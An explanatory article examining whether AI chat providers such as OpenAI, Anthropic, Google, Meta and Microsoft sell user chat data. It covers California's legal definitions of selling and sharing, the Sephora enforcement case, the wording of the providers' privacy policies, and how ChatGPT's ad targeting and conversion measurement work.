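# Whether AI chat providers can be trusted not to sell user data

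## What do AI chat providers hold, and what counts as selling it?

AI chat services answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Perplexity. People use them to fix code and draft letters, and also to talk about illnesses, debts and marriages. The providers keep records of these conversations and commonly tell users that they do not sell this data. How much this promise protects users depends partly on what "sell" means. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so California's definition matters most there. It is much broader than the everyday meaning, and the large American providers must follow it when they serve Californians.

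### What the services store

AI chat providers hold users' prompts and the model's replies. Users also upload documents, images, videos and voice recordings, as King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, their review of six American developers' privacy policies. The service typically gives each chat an ID, a web address and a short title, often drawn from the prompt. Many services offer chat history and file uploads only to people who sign in. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Tracking Conversations* because signing in ties the record to a name and an email address, whereas an ordinary website might have only a browser cookie.

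Several services also keep memories, which are short notes about the user that the model uses in later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data under European law and donated it. Users had asked for only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, though this figure is rough because a language model sorted the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Psychological details, such as a fear of failure, appeared in 52%. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not proactively remember sensitive information, yet 35% of the participants had memories that mentioned their health.

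King and colleagues think a chat can disclose far more context than a search query because the back-and-forth encourages people to say more. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots, adds that chatbot users explain their struggles outright and in detail, while a search engine company has to infer most of what it knows about a person.

The one direct comparison of chats with search histories gives a more mixed result. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about work, education, habits and mood. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. They asked a language model to guess each person's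 traits from one source at a time, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1 using weighted F1, which penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. Guesses from chats scored higher than guesses from Google searches on age (0.54 against 0.44), education (0.78 against 0.73) and voting preference (0.52 against 0.46). Google searches gave better guesses than chats on gender and income, and YouTube searches gave the best guesses on religion.

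So the two kinds of record are about equally good for guessing who somebody is. But Zaman and Garimella had first removed the chat messages in which people openly stated things like their age, religion or family role. That was the right design for their question, though it removed much of what makes chats different. A raw chat history lets a reader make the same guesses and also contains the person's own account of what is going on in their life.

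### Five ways for someone else to benefit

A provider that holds such records can turn them to somebody's advantage by quite different routes:

1. It can sell a copy for cash, for instance to a data broker.
2. It can disclose data to advertising companies. Usually this happens through trackers, pieces of third-party code such as the Meta Pixel that report what a user does on a page. The report often carries an identifier, such as a cookie ID or a scrambled ("hashed") email address, which lets the advertising company recognize the same person elsewhere. There may be no payment at all.
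3. It can target advertising in-house. The provider's own software picks advertisements to suit the conversation, and the advertiser pays for the placement without ever receiving the chat.
4. It can pass data to service providers, such as a cloud host or a customer-support firm, that handle the data on its behalf.
5. It can transfer the data along with the company. Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, is going through this now: Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, reports that adults' chat histories will go to the new owner if the court approves the deal.

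In everyday speech, only exchanging data for money counts as selling it, so a company could do everything else on the list and still sincerely say that it never sells anyone's data.

### Where the promise is written

The promise normally appears in the provider's privacy policy. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define this policy as the statement in which a business describes its online and offline information practices and consumers' rights over their data. The company writes it, usually through its lawyers, and normally reserves the right to change it. It is mainly a notice that the law requires the company to publish, and regulators can act if the company's conduct does not match it. The terms of service, which the company also drafts and revises, are a separate contract that a user accepts on opening an account. They cover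 matters like payment, acceptable use, liability and disputes. A user may have to read several documents to find out what happens to a chat. King and colleagues found that OpenAI relied on at least six, and that some of the material from the companies they studied was in FAQ pages.

### "Sell", "share" and "service provider" in California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit companies that do business in the state and either earn more than about $25 million a year or deal in personal information on a large scale. Only California residents have rights under it, according to the California Attorney General's public guide, *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. The definitions are in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a stalled proposal to amend a different part of the section, reprints the section in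 full.

Personal information means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household. Inferences count if they go into a profile of the person's preferences, psychology or attitudes, so a chatbot's saved memories seem to qualify. Deidentified data do not count, but only if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer. Deleting names from a chat log probably doesn't meet that standard. Zaman and Garimella's model still inferred people's country (0.86) and gender (0.76) after the filtering.

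A business *sells* personal information when it passes the information to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration", where consideration means what one side of a bargain gives in return. The business can do this in almost any way, including by renting the information, disclosing it or making it available. It is not a sale if the user intentionally directs the business to disclose the data, or if the data go to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy. The definition also doesn't cover a company that mines its own users' chats without passing them to a third party.

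A business *shares* personal information when it passes the information to a third party for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which means choosing ads for a person based on what they did on other companies' sites and apps. This counts as sharing whether or not anyone pays. For example, a chatbot company shares a user's data if it tells an advertising network that she asked about knee surgery and the network then shows her clinic ads on a news site. Showing her the same ads inside the chat, based only on the chat, does not count as sharing.

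A *service provider* is a firm that processes personal information on a business's behalf under a written contract. Such a firm is not a third party, so giving it data is neither selling nor sharing. The contract must forbid the firm to sell or share the data, use them for purposes outside the contract, or (with some exceptions) combine them with data from elsewhere. Under the regulations, the contract must also name specific purposes, and a service provider may not supply cross-context behavioral advertising. The firm may make some use of the data to improve its own product. In one of the regulations' examples, a delivery company may use its clients' address lists to spot faulty addresses, but may not compile those addresses to sell to data brokers. If the contract does not meet these requirements, the recipient is not a service provider, and the disclosure may count as a sale.

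Applied to the five routes, the definitions come out like this:

| Route | Is it selling? | Is it sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sold for cash | Yes | Only if it is for cross-context advertising |
| Disclosure to advertising companies | Yes, if the provider gets something of value in return | Yes, if it is for cross-context advertising |
| In-house ad targeting | No | No |
| Handling by service providers | No, if the contract meets the rules | No, if the contract meets the rules |
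| Transfer with the company | No | No |

Selling personal information is legal in California, but a company that sells or shares it must disclose this and offer an opt-out link. The company must also obey the Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers send to every site to opt the user out automatically. It needs permission before selling the information of consumers it knows are under 16. It may not tell customers that it doesn't sell their information if it does.

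### Sephora

For the first two years of the Act, nobody outside the attorney general's office could be sure whether ordinary web trackers amounted to a sale. National Law Review's *The Million Dollar Question* (2021) recounts that when businesses asked, the attorney general declined to give a general answer and said it depended on whether there was valuable consideration, whether the consumer had directed the disclosure, and whether the recipients were service providers.

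In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Like most online shops, Sephora let outside companies run tracking software on its site. Those companies could see whether a shopper used a MacBook or a Dell, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her cart, and her precise location. In return, Sephora received free or discounted analytics and advertising benefits rather than cash, and the attorney general's complaint treated those benefits as payment. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* quotes the key passage, which counts both trading data "for analytics" and trading it "for an advertising option" as sales.

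Sephora might have avoided the enforcement action if the tracking companies had been its service providers, but it did not have the necessary contracts with all of them, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Attorney General Settles First Ever CCPA Enforcement Action* notes. Kelley Drye's *California Attorney General's First CCPA Settlement Sends Strong Signals* adds that Sephora's privacy policy had told customers it did not sell personal information. Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, to tell customers that it sells their data and to let them opt out.

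A Sephora spokesperson told Courthouse News, correctly, that the Act does not use "sale" in the traditional sense. Few shoppers would describe a discount on web statistics as a sale of their data. Because Sephora settled, the attorney general's reading was never tested in a contested trial, but the attorney general can bring cases, which is enough to make most companies careful. The argument has mattered less since 2023, when the Act began to cover "sharing" as a separate category. Trackers that feed cross-context advertising now fall under the Act whether or not the business gets something of value in return. For plain analytics, that is still the question.

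### The same test on a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot company installs a free analytics tool that collects page titles by default. A user asks how to leave an abusive husband, and the service titles the chat "Leaving an abusive husband". The tool sends that title to the analytics company, together with the user's cookie ID. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found several real services passing titles or prompts to third parties.

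The title is personal information, since the cookie ID links it to her. She did not direct the disclosure, because she meant to write only to the chatbot and has probably never heard of the analytics company. Clicking "I agree" on the terms of service doesn't change this. Under the Act, accepting broad terms that mix data practices with unrelated matters is not consent.

Whether this is a sale then depends on the contract and the consideration. If the contract limits the analytics company to measuring how people use the chatbot, and contains the other terms the regulations require, the company is a service provider and there is no sale, even though the tool is free. The company may use the titles to improve its analytics, but may not merge them with data from its other clients to build a profile of her.

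If the company instead signed up under standard terms that let the analytics firm use the data for its own business, the firm is a third party, and the chatbot company has received a free tool in exchange for access to its users' data. Sephora had the same kind of arrangement with its shoppers' data, and on the attorney general's reading it is a sale. The case would be less clear if the chatbot company paid full price for the tool, because it could say that it got nothing for the data. Under the regulations, though, a disclosure without a proper contract may still count as a sale. And if the firm uses chat titles to target advertisements at the user on other sites, the chatbot company has shared her data, regardless of whether anyone paid.

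In all of these versions, the same title and cookie ID leave the user's browser. Jazlan and colleagues could record that kind of traffic on 20 real chatbots, but the contracts that determine whether it is a sale are not part of it.

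## What do the providers promise today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that they do not "sell" personal data. The quotation marks signal the word's legal meaning, which in California is broader than the everyday one. However, both companies may share some personal data to advertise their own products, and the promise not to sell doesn't cover this because California law treats it as a separate activity. Google's assurance about its Gemini app is about whether it uses chats to choose ads. None of these promises apply to other providers, such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which publish their own terms.

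The current American terms for ChatGPT are in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which dates from September 10. For Claude, a revised policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists the changes. The two companies compare like this:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Says it does not sell personal data | Yes (September 2026) | Yes (July 2026) |
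| Says it does not share data for advertising | No. It shares some data to advertise its own products, and users can opt out (September 2026) | No. It may also share data to advertise its own products, and users can opt out (May 2026) |
| Shows ads in the chat | Yes, on the Free and Go plans (October 2026) | No (July 2026) |
| Uses chats to target those ads | Yes (October 2026) | Has no such ads |
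| Consumer and business terms differ | Yes (September 2026) | Yes (July 2026) |

The last row matters to anyone who uses a chatbot at work. Both policies exclude "content that we process on behalf of customers of our business offerings". A comparison of Anthropic's January and July texts by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, shows that the wording is identical. The provider's contract with the business customer governs that content instead, so an employee would have to ask the employer what it agreed to. OpenAI's no-sale sentence also does not bind the makers of apps that run on an OpenAI model through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model.

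### What "to advertisers" leaves out

ChatGPT has carried ads in the United States since February 9, 2026. By August they had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a Free user can turn the ads off in return for fewer messages and the loss of some tools. A Go subscriber doesn't have this option and has to move up to a more expensive plan or back down to Free.

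On the same page, OpenAI answers no to the question of whether it shares conversations with advertisers, and adds that "we never sell your data to advertisers". It probably mentions only advertisers because the question was about them. Read literally, the sentence doesn't rule out sales to data brokers, insurers or other AI developers looking for training data, but nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that it sells to any of these. Further down the page, OpenAI says "we never sell user data" without naming a buyer, and the no-sale sentence in its privacy policy doesn't name one either.

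The bigger problem is who counts as an advertiser. Inside ChatGPT, advertisers are companies with something to sell, such as grocery chains. OpenAI says they never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses, among other data. But OpenAI also advertises itself on other companies' sites and apps, where it is the advertiser and its partners are social networks and large advertising platforms.

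OpenAI does send data to those partners. In a separate help article, OpenAI explains that they can receive cookie IDs, IP addresses, and hashed email addresses and phone numbers. They can also learn whether someone signed up for the free tier or visited a page about a certain product. They do not receive conversations or uploaded files. OpenAI says the identifiers do not show a person's real-life identity, but also that partners can use them to match people to accounts on their own services. A social network that already has a member's email address can compute the same hash and learn that the member uses ChatGPT.

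OpenAI states in its US policy that some marketing partners "are not service providers" and that sending them data counts as sharing for cross-context behavioral advertising. Users can opt out in their settings or through the Global Privacy Control, and OpenAI says it does not share data this way for users it knows to be under 18. OpenAI classes the practice as sharing only, but it is less clear whether it is also a sale. In the Sephora case, California's attorney general treated advertising benefits as payment, and OpenAI presumably gets better-targeted ads by sending the data.

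De-identified data are another gap. OpenAI's no-sale promise covers personal data, but the company reserves the right to share data with third parties once it has aggregated them or removed identifying information. It promises not to reidentify such data unless the law requires it. How well this protects users depends on how thoroughly OpenAI removes the identifying information.

OpenAI itself chooses ads based on the current conversation, even when personalization is off. When it is on, OpenAI also uses past chats and memories. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but OpenAI limits this statement to "this early test" and says it may explore "additional measurement insights" later. These could range from a finer breakdown of the totals to much more revealing data.

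Europeans get somewhat different terms. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24, covers the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The US policy involves marketing partners, while the European one involves only vendors and service providers that act on OpenAI's instructions. Personalized ads require the user's consent. Users who refuse may still get "generic" ads, unless they pay for an ad-free plan or accept tighter limits on a free one. OpenAI can base these generic ads on the current chat, so refusing consent keeps a user's history out of the ad system but not the current conversation.

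### Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would not carry ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements the user did not ask for. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would give it a motive to keep people chatting longer, and that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

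Anthropic says it wants to make Claude more widely available without selling users' attention or data to advertisers, but it adds a reservation: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons". Anthropic has therefore promised to explain a change, but it has not promised to warn users beforehand. It also hasn't said what would happen to the chats people wrote while Claude was ad-free. This omission is more serious, because users could not take back what they had already told Claude.

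Still, admitting that a decision could change is more candid than leaving this unsaid. Anthropic also has a business reason to keep its promise. It earns its money from enterprise contracts and subscriptions, and putting ads in its product could damage the trust that helps it sell to businesses. The promise will probably last about as long as that business model does.

It is also a promise about ads in Claude, not about data. Anthropic can still advertise Claude elsewhere, and a clause in its policy that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 lets users opt out of "sharing your personal data for targeted advertising" of Anthropic's products. The clause does not specify which data. Under Anthropic's *Cookie Policy*, users can opt out through a link on its website or through Global Privacy Control, a browser setting. Anthropic does not respond to "Do Not Track", a similar browser setting, so turning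 on only that setting does not opt a user out.

Anthropic also allows shopping through Claude, as long as the user starts it, and says it is particularly interested in having Claude handle a purchase from start to finish. If a user connects an outside service, Claude may send it the user's prompts and Claude's replies, which the outside company handles under its own privacy policy. California law does not count such a disclosure as a sale when the user intentionally directs it.

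Anthropic says it does not sell personal data "as that term is defined by applicable laws and regulations", so the promise depends on where the user lives. California's broad definition applies to users there. King and colleagues counted 19 other states with consumer privacy laws in 2025, which left about thirty with no such law to supply a definition. Anthropic seems unlikely to start a data-selling business just for those states, but their residents have a weaker basis for holding it to its promise.

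Clauses of this kind are very common. ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data* lists them for 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. That count is probably too high, because the examples it groups with Anthropic's sentence include a clause about transferring contact data to whoever buys the company, which is not really a promise not to sell data.

### Gemini's present tense

Google's privacy page for the Gemini apps, last updated on October 26, includes a question about whether Google uses people's Gemini chats to show them ads (Google, 2026). ConductAtlas recorded two successive versions of the page in which Google answered that the chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that it will clearly communicate any change.

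That answer describes what Google does now and promises only that Google will tell people if this changes. It doesn't rule out a change or guarantee any particular amount of notice, so Google could start using Gemini chats to choose ads and announce it the same day without breaking its promise.

Google does seem to be preparing for such a change. On December 5, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on a job listing from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that pointed to ads based on users' conversations. Two days later, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that the job was for an engineering director who would develop ads for the Gemini app, using context from several messages in a chat to find relevant ones. By then Google had made the job title less explicit but had not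 changed the description.

Google's answer is hard to treat as a lasting commitment while the company's job listing seeks someone to build what Google says it doesn't do. Google could still drop the plan before launch, as companies often do.

The answer also covers only the Gemini apps. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, is a separate product and already has ads. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported in October that Google was extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, adding sponsored results to follow-up questions. Few users are likely to know that different promises apply to the two products.

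### Why trackers disagree

Sites that monitor privacy policies are useful for finding changes, but they can give contradictory accounts of the same company. According to a March 2026 ConductAtlas record, OpenAI says it neither sells personal data nor shares it for cross-context advertising. In its September US policy, OpenAI says it may share data for this purpose. Both can be accurate, because the March record covers a separate policy for the rest of the world.

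A second case looks more like a mistake. In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a "Transparency Removal" and warned that OpenAI's policy no longer told Free and Go users how to control ad personalization or which data partners were involved. The September US policy does mention user settings for personalized ads and states that OpenAI receives information, such as purchase records, from advertisers and other data partners. The May entry also directs Korean users to a special addendum. The most likely explanation is that the tracker compared the US policy with an edition for other countries and mistook the difference for a deletion.

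Even an accurate record goes out of date. ConductAtlas found Anthropic's no-sale sentence in a copy from September 12. By late October it had captured a newer version but had not yet checked whether the sentence was still there. The only safe place to check is the provider's own page for the user's region.

### How much there is to read

A provider's promises about user data are rarely all on one page. King and colleagues at Stanford University studied the privacy documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed the links to related documents. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find documents that appear only during sign-up or in the settings. Then they sorted the contents by hand, using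 categories from California's privacy act, some from European law, and extra ones for practices such as training models on chats.

All six companies had spread their terms for chat data across multiple documents. The researchers concluded that the policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices. The researchers' three main questions, however, were whether companies train on chats, what personal data this involves, and how users can refuse. All six appeared to train on chats by default, which is in-house use rather than selling.

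The study includes an example of disclosure that no promise about selling data would have prevented. When users shared ChatGPT conversations with other people, OpenAI posted them on the web, where search engines could index them and strangers could read them. It withdrew the feature after a public backlash. Amazon did much the same with shared chats from its Nova chatbot, but left out the user's name.

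The study doesn't cover ads in ChatGPT, which arrived nine months after its cutoff date. Anthropic has added four entries to its list of policy changes since then, although one did little more than change a date. Users have no less to read than before. To find out how their data are used in advertising, an American ChatGPT user now needs five documents: the privacy policy, the cookie notice, the help page on ads in ChatGPT, the help article on OpenAI's own marketing, and the company's advertising principles.

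### Which promises reach into the future

Some of these statements only describe what a company does now, while others commit it to something later:

| Statement | What kind of promise it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI does not sell personal data (US privacy policy) | Present practice |
| Anthropic does not sell personal data (privacy policy) | Present practice, though Anthropic also calls it a commitment |
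| Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads | Present practice, with a commitment to announce any change |
| ChatGPT does not show ads near health or politics | Present practice, which OpenAI's announcement limits to the test period |
| OpenAI will never sell user data | Commitment about the future |
| ChatGPT conversations will always stay private | Commitment about the future |
| OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads | Commitment about the future |
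| Claude will remain ad-free | Commitment with a stated exception: Anthropic may revisit it and explain why |

OpenAI makes its "never" and "always" promises on a help page and in an announcement. Its privacy policy uses the present tense, and OpenAI reserves the right to update the policy by posting a new version, unless the law requires some other notice.

OpenAI's commitments also aren't stronger than Anthropic's just because they contain no exception. OpenAI uses "private" to mean that advertisers cannot see the conversations, and it can keep that promise while its own systems use every conversation to choose ads. Anthropic has left itself room to change its promise, but while the promise stands, Claude has no ads for a conversation to influence.

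## How can a provider earn advertising money from chats without selling them?

A chat provider can sell ad space beside conversations and target the ads itself, without handing the conversations to advertisers. ChatGPT is the largest example. Its ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after they launched, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

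### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

An advertiser gives OpenAI a headline, a short text, an image, a link and "context hints" that describe suitable conversations. The hints guide the matching, but they are looser than the exact keywords an advertiser can buy on a search engine. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media tried this by buying two ads that began "ChatGPT isn't private". In its hint, 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy or current technology.

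When a user sends a message, OpenAI's ad system looks for ads that fit the conversation. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the chat and runs the ad auction. OpenAI says this system is separate from the model that writes the answers, and that ads do not influence the answers.

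If several ads fit, OpenAI picks one through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The weighting favors ads that suit the chat, and "second-price" means that the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. OpenAI's advertiser guide doesn't include the formula, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose that Dana, an invented user on the Free plan, asks which boots to buy for a wet week of hiking:

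| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot shop | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Department store | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Travel insurer | $5.00 | 0.3 | 1.50 |

The boot shop wins even though its bid is the lowest. If Dana clicks, the shop pays $2.50, because $2.50 × 0.8 equals the department store's score of 2.00. If she doesn't click, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad sold this way, so it has a financial reason to work out what she wants.

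To choose ads, OpenAI uses the current chat and basic context such as the user's language and general location. If personalization is on, it also uses her past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. For example, mentioning a tight budget in March could lead to an ad for a discount shop in October.

Advertisers can also upload their own customer lists. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that these can contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. An advertiser can then show ads only to people on the list, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. The advertiser does not see which people matched, and OpenAI says it usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.

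When OpenAI launched ads in February, it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". One is presumably the rule that an advertiser's list must match at least 25,000 users before the advertiser can aim ads at them. This should stop someone from aiming an ad at an ex-wife, but a large bank can still aim one at its own borrowers.

### Who sees the ads

By October 21, ads on the Free and Go plans were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PPC Land (2026) reports that people who use ChatGPT without logging in have seen ads since April. It also reports that advertisers at first had to commit at least $200,000, but Cox found that by October almost anyone could buy an ad.

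OpenAI shows no ads in Temporary Chats or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that some health and finance companies may still advertise, under rules that changed four times between March and August. A telehealth company can therefore reach someone planning a gym routine, but not someone describing symptoms.

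OpenAI's software must recognize that a chat is about symptoms before it can keep an ad out of it. The rule also covers only where ads appear. OpenAI does not state on its help page whether last week's chat about an illness can influence an ad beside today's chat about holidays.

According to the same page, OpenAI had not yet introduced personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland in October.

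### How OpenAI finds out whether Dana bought the boots

Advertisers want to know whether their ads lead to purchases. Finding this out, called conversion measurement, requires matching an ad in ChatGPT to an order in a shop. OpenAI does the matching with data the shop sends it.

Suppose Dana signed up for ChatGPT as dana@example.com. On Monday she clicks the boot shop's ad on her phone. OpenAI adds a coded click reference to the link, and the OpenAI Pixel, a tracker the shop has installed on its site, saves the reference in a cookie. OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel* says the tracker treats visitors as consenting to measurement by default, unless the shop changes this setting or a refusal is already stored.

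On Wednesday Dana buys the boots for $140. The shop can report the order through the pixel or directly from its own server. OpenAI's *Conversions API*, the guide to the server route, lists what the shop may send:

- the order number, time, amount and product name
- the click reference
- hashed versions of her email address, phone number and name
- her city, ZIP code, IP address and browser type

If she buys on the same phone, OpenAI can use the click reference to match the purchase to Monday's click. If she buys on her laptop, which doesn't have the cookie, OpenAI can use her hashed email address instead. Hashing always turns dana@example.com into the same 64 characters, so OpenAI can match the shop's hash to her account. A social network can match the hashes that OpenAI sends out in the same way.

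OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains that since August, the pixel has by default detected contact details that customers type into forms and hashed them before sending them. A shop can opt out.

If Dana sees the ad and buys within a day without clicking, OpenAI can count the purchase as a "view-through" conversion. To make this possible, OpenAI recommends that shops send all their conversion events, not just those with a click reference. It therefore receives records of purchases by people who never clicked one of its ads, and presumably by some who have never used ChatGPT.

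By the end of the week, each side knows the following:

| | Boot shop | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What Dana wrote in the chat | No | Yes |
| That she came from a ChatGPT ad | Yes, if the shop labels its link | Yes |
| That she bought boots for $140 | Yes | Yes, if the shop reports it |
| Campaign totals | 40,000 views, 400 clicks, 12 purchases, $1,000 spent | The same |

The shop learns that it spent about $83 on ads per purchase. OpenAI may add statistical estimates to the purchase count where it cannot match an order directly. OpenAI learns more than the shop, because it can link the order to the conversation.

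None of this breaks a promise not to sell data, because the shop sends the purchase record to OpenAI. In California, the shop may be the one selling or sharing personal information, much as Sephora did, unless OpenAI acts as its service provider.

OpenAI says it "does not currently use" data from the server route to personalize ads for individual users. A shop can mark an order to exclude it from any such use in the future, but orders are included by default, and the shop makes that choice, not Dana. OpenAI has also quickly expanded the range of data it accepts. In an August version of the same guide, it told shops not to send phone numbers, even hashed ones. By November it accepted hashed phone numbers, hashed names and Android advertising IDs.

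Some of the incoming data are sensitive. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that in a test of American telehealth sites, the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. According to OpenAI's documentation, the pixel automatically adds only the page's "origin", which normally means the site's address without the particular page. The telehealth site may have supplied the rest, or the pixel may collect more than the documentation describes. Either way, OpenAI received a health detail from outside ChatGPT, where its rule about ads near health chats doesn't apply.

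### What a click gives away

OpenAI says advertisers get only totals, which is a fair description of the reports it sends them. But when a user clicks an ad, the advertiser can see that particular visitor arrive on its own site.

A law firm might ask OpenAI to show its ad beside conversations about leaving a spouse, and label the ad's link "chatgpt-divorce". Sam asks ChatGPT how child custody works, clicks the ad, and gives his email address to download a free guide. The firm never sees his chat, but it has his address and knows from the label that he responded to an ad that OpenAI tries to place beside conversations about separation.

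How much this reveals depends on how well OpenAI matches ads to chats. If 60% of the people who click were discussing their own separation, the firm would have a 60% chance of being right about Sam. With poor matching the chance could be far lower, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests that at least some of the matching was poor in August. Search ads leak information in the same way, since a firm that buys the keyword "divorce lawyer" can guess what its visitors typed. But a context hint can describe a whole situation, which people rarely type into a search box.

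Customer lists could make the inference much more precise. Suppose a bank uploads the email addresses of 60,000 borrowers, 30,000 of whom use ChatGPT. It limits an ad campaign to those users and targets conversations about struggling with loan payments. One borrower clicks the ad and logs in to her bank account. The bank now has good reason to suspect that she has told ChatGPT about money trouble, even though OpenAI has disclosed neither her chat nor her name.

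OpenAI may well forbid this. It has separate rules for customer lists, and the three sensitive topics it names are only examples, so debt could be another. But the bank would need only the ad system's ordinary features, and OpenAI would have to notice what the bank was doing to enforce a ban.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta AI has no ads in the chat. Instead, since December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to choose the ads they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. A person who asks Meta AI about hiking trails might then see ads for boots on Instagram. This is also in-house targeting, since the chat never has to leave Meta. But it is harder to notice than an ad under a ChatGPT answer, which visibly relates to the conversation above it, because the Instagram ad could be based on anything she has done online.

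Meta leaves out users in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It also says it will not use conversations about topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation, though *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) points to open questions about how it will handle those topics. Outside the excluded regions, Zoltan found no setting that stops Meta from using the chats. Users can only limit the effect, for example by keeping WhatsApp out of the Accounts Center, which links a person's accounts.

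Microsoft's approach with Copilot is closer to OpenAI's. The ads appear below the reply, and the system chooses them using the whole conversation in that session. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), an "ad voice" introduces each ad by explaining how it relates to the chat. This tells users why they are seeing the ad but also makes it sound more like part of the conversation. ChatGPT's chat model, by contrast, cannot see the ad unless the user shares it.

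Copilot shows its ads to signed-in users who do not have Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software subscription. Zoltan reports that personalized ads can also draw on chat history, memories and other Microsoft data, and that users can turn this off under "Personalization" in the settings. Of the smaller services, Perplexity phased out its ads in late 2025. In August 2025, xAI promised advertisers paid placements in Grok, but Zoltan found no sign of a launch.

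### Does keeping chats in-house keep them private?

OpenAI argues that it earns advertising money from chats without selling them. A meal-kit company, for example, can reach people who ask for recipes without learning who they are or what they wrote, and the money helps pay for free access to ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. But the measures were OpenAI's own, and the report came before the ad system had most of its present features.

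In-house targeting is clearly better than selling chats, partly for a reason OpenAI does not give. Once a data broker has a copy of a chat, the user has little hope of getting it back. If the chat stays with one company, the user can delete it in one place and hold one company responsible.

Critics mostly accept that advertisers don't get the chats, but they worry about what advertising does to the company that keeps them. Zach Edwards, who co-founded the ad-research company DecryptAds, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog", meaning that it was adding ads gradually so that users wouldn't notice the effect on their privacy. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February, compared its plans to Facebook's early decisions about advertising. PPC Land reports that she warned that commercial pressure would tie the company ever more closely to the ad business. *Privacy and Safety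 Experiences and Concerns* found that women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health feared their questions would be used to target ads at them.

Events since February fit Hitzig's warning fairly well. OpenAI began by matching ads to topics and reporting views and clicks. By August it had added customer lists, the pixel and campaigns aimed at purchases, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). But these additions mainly bring in data from shops. They don't show that OpenAI now collects more from chats, and ChatGPT was already saving memories before it had ads.

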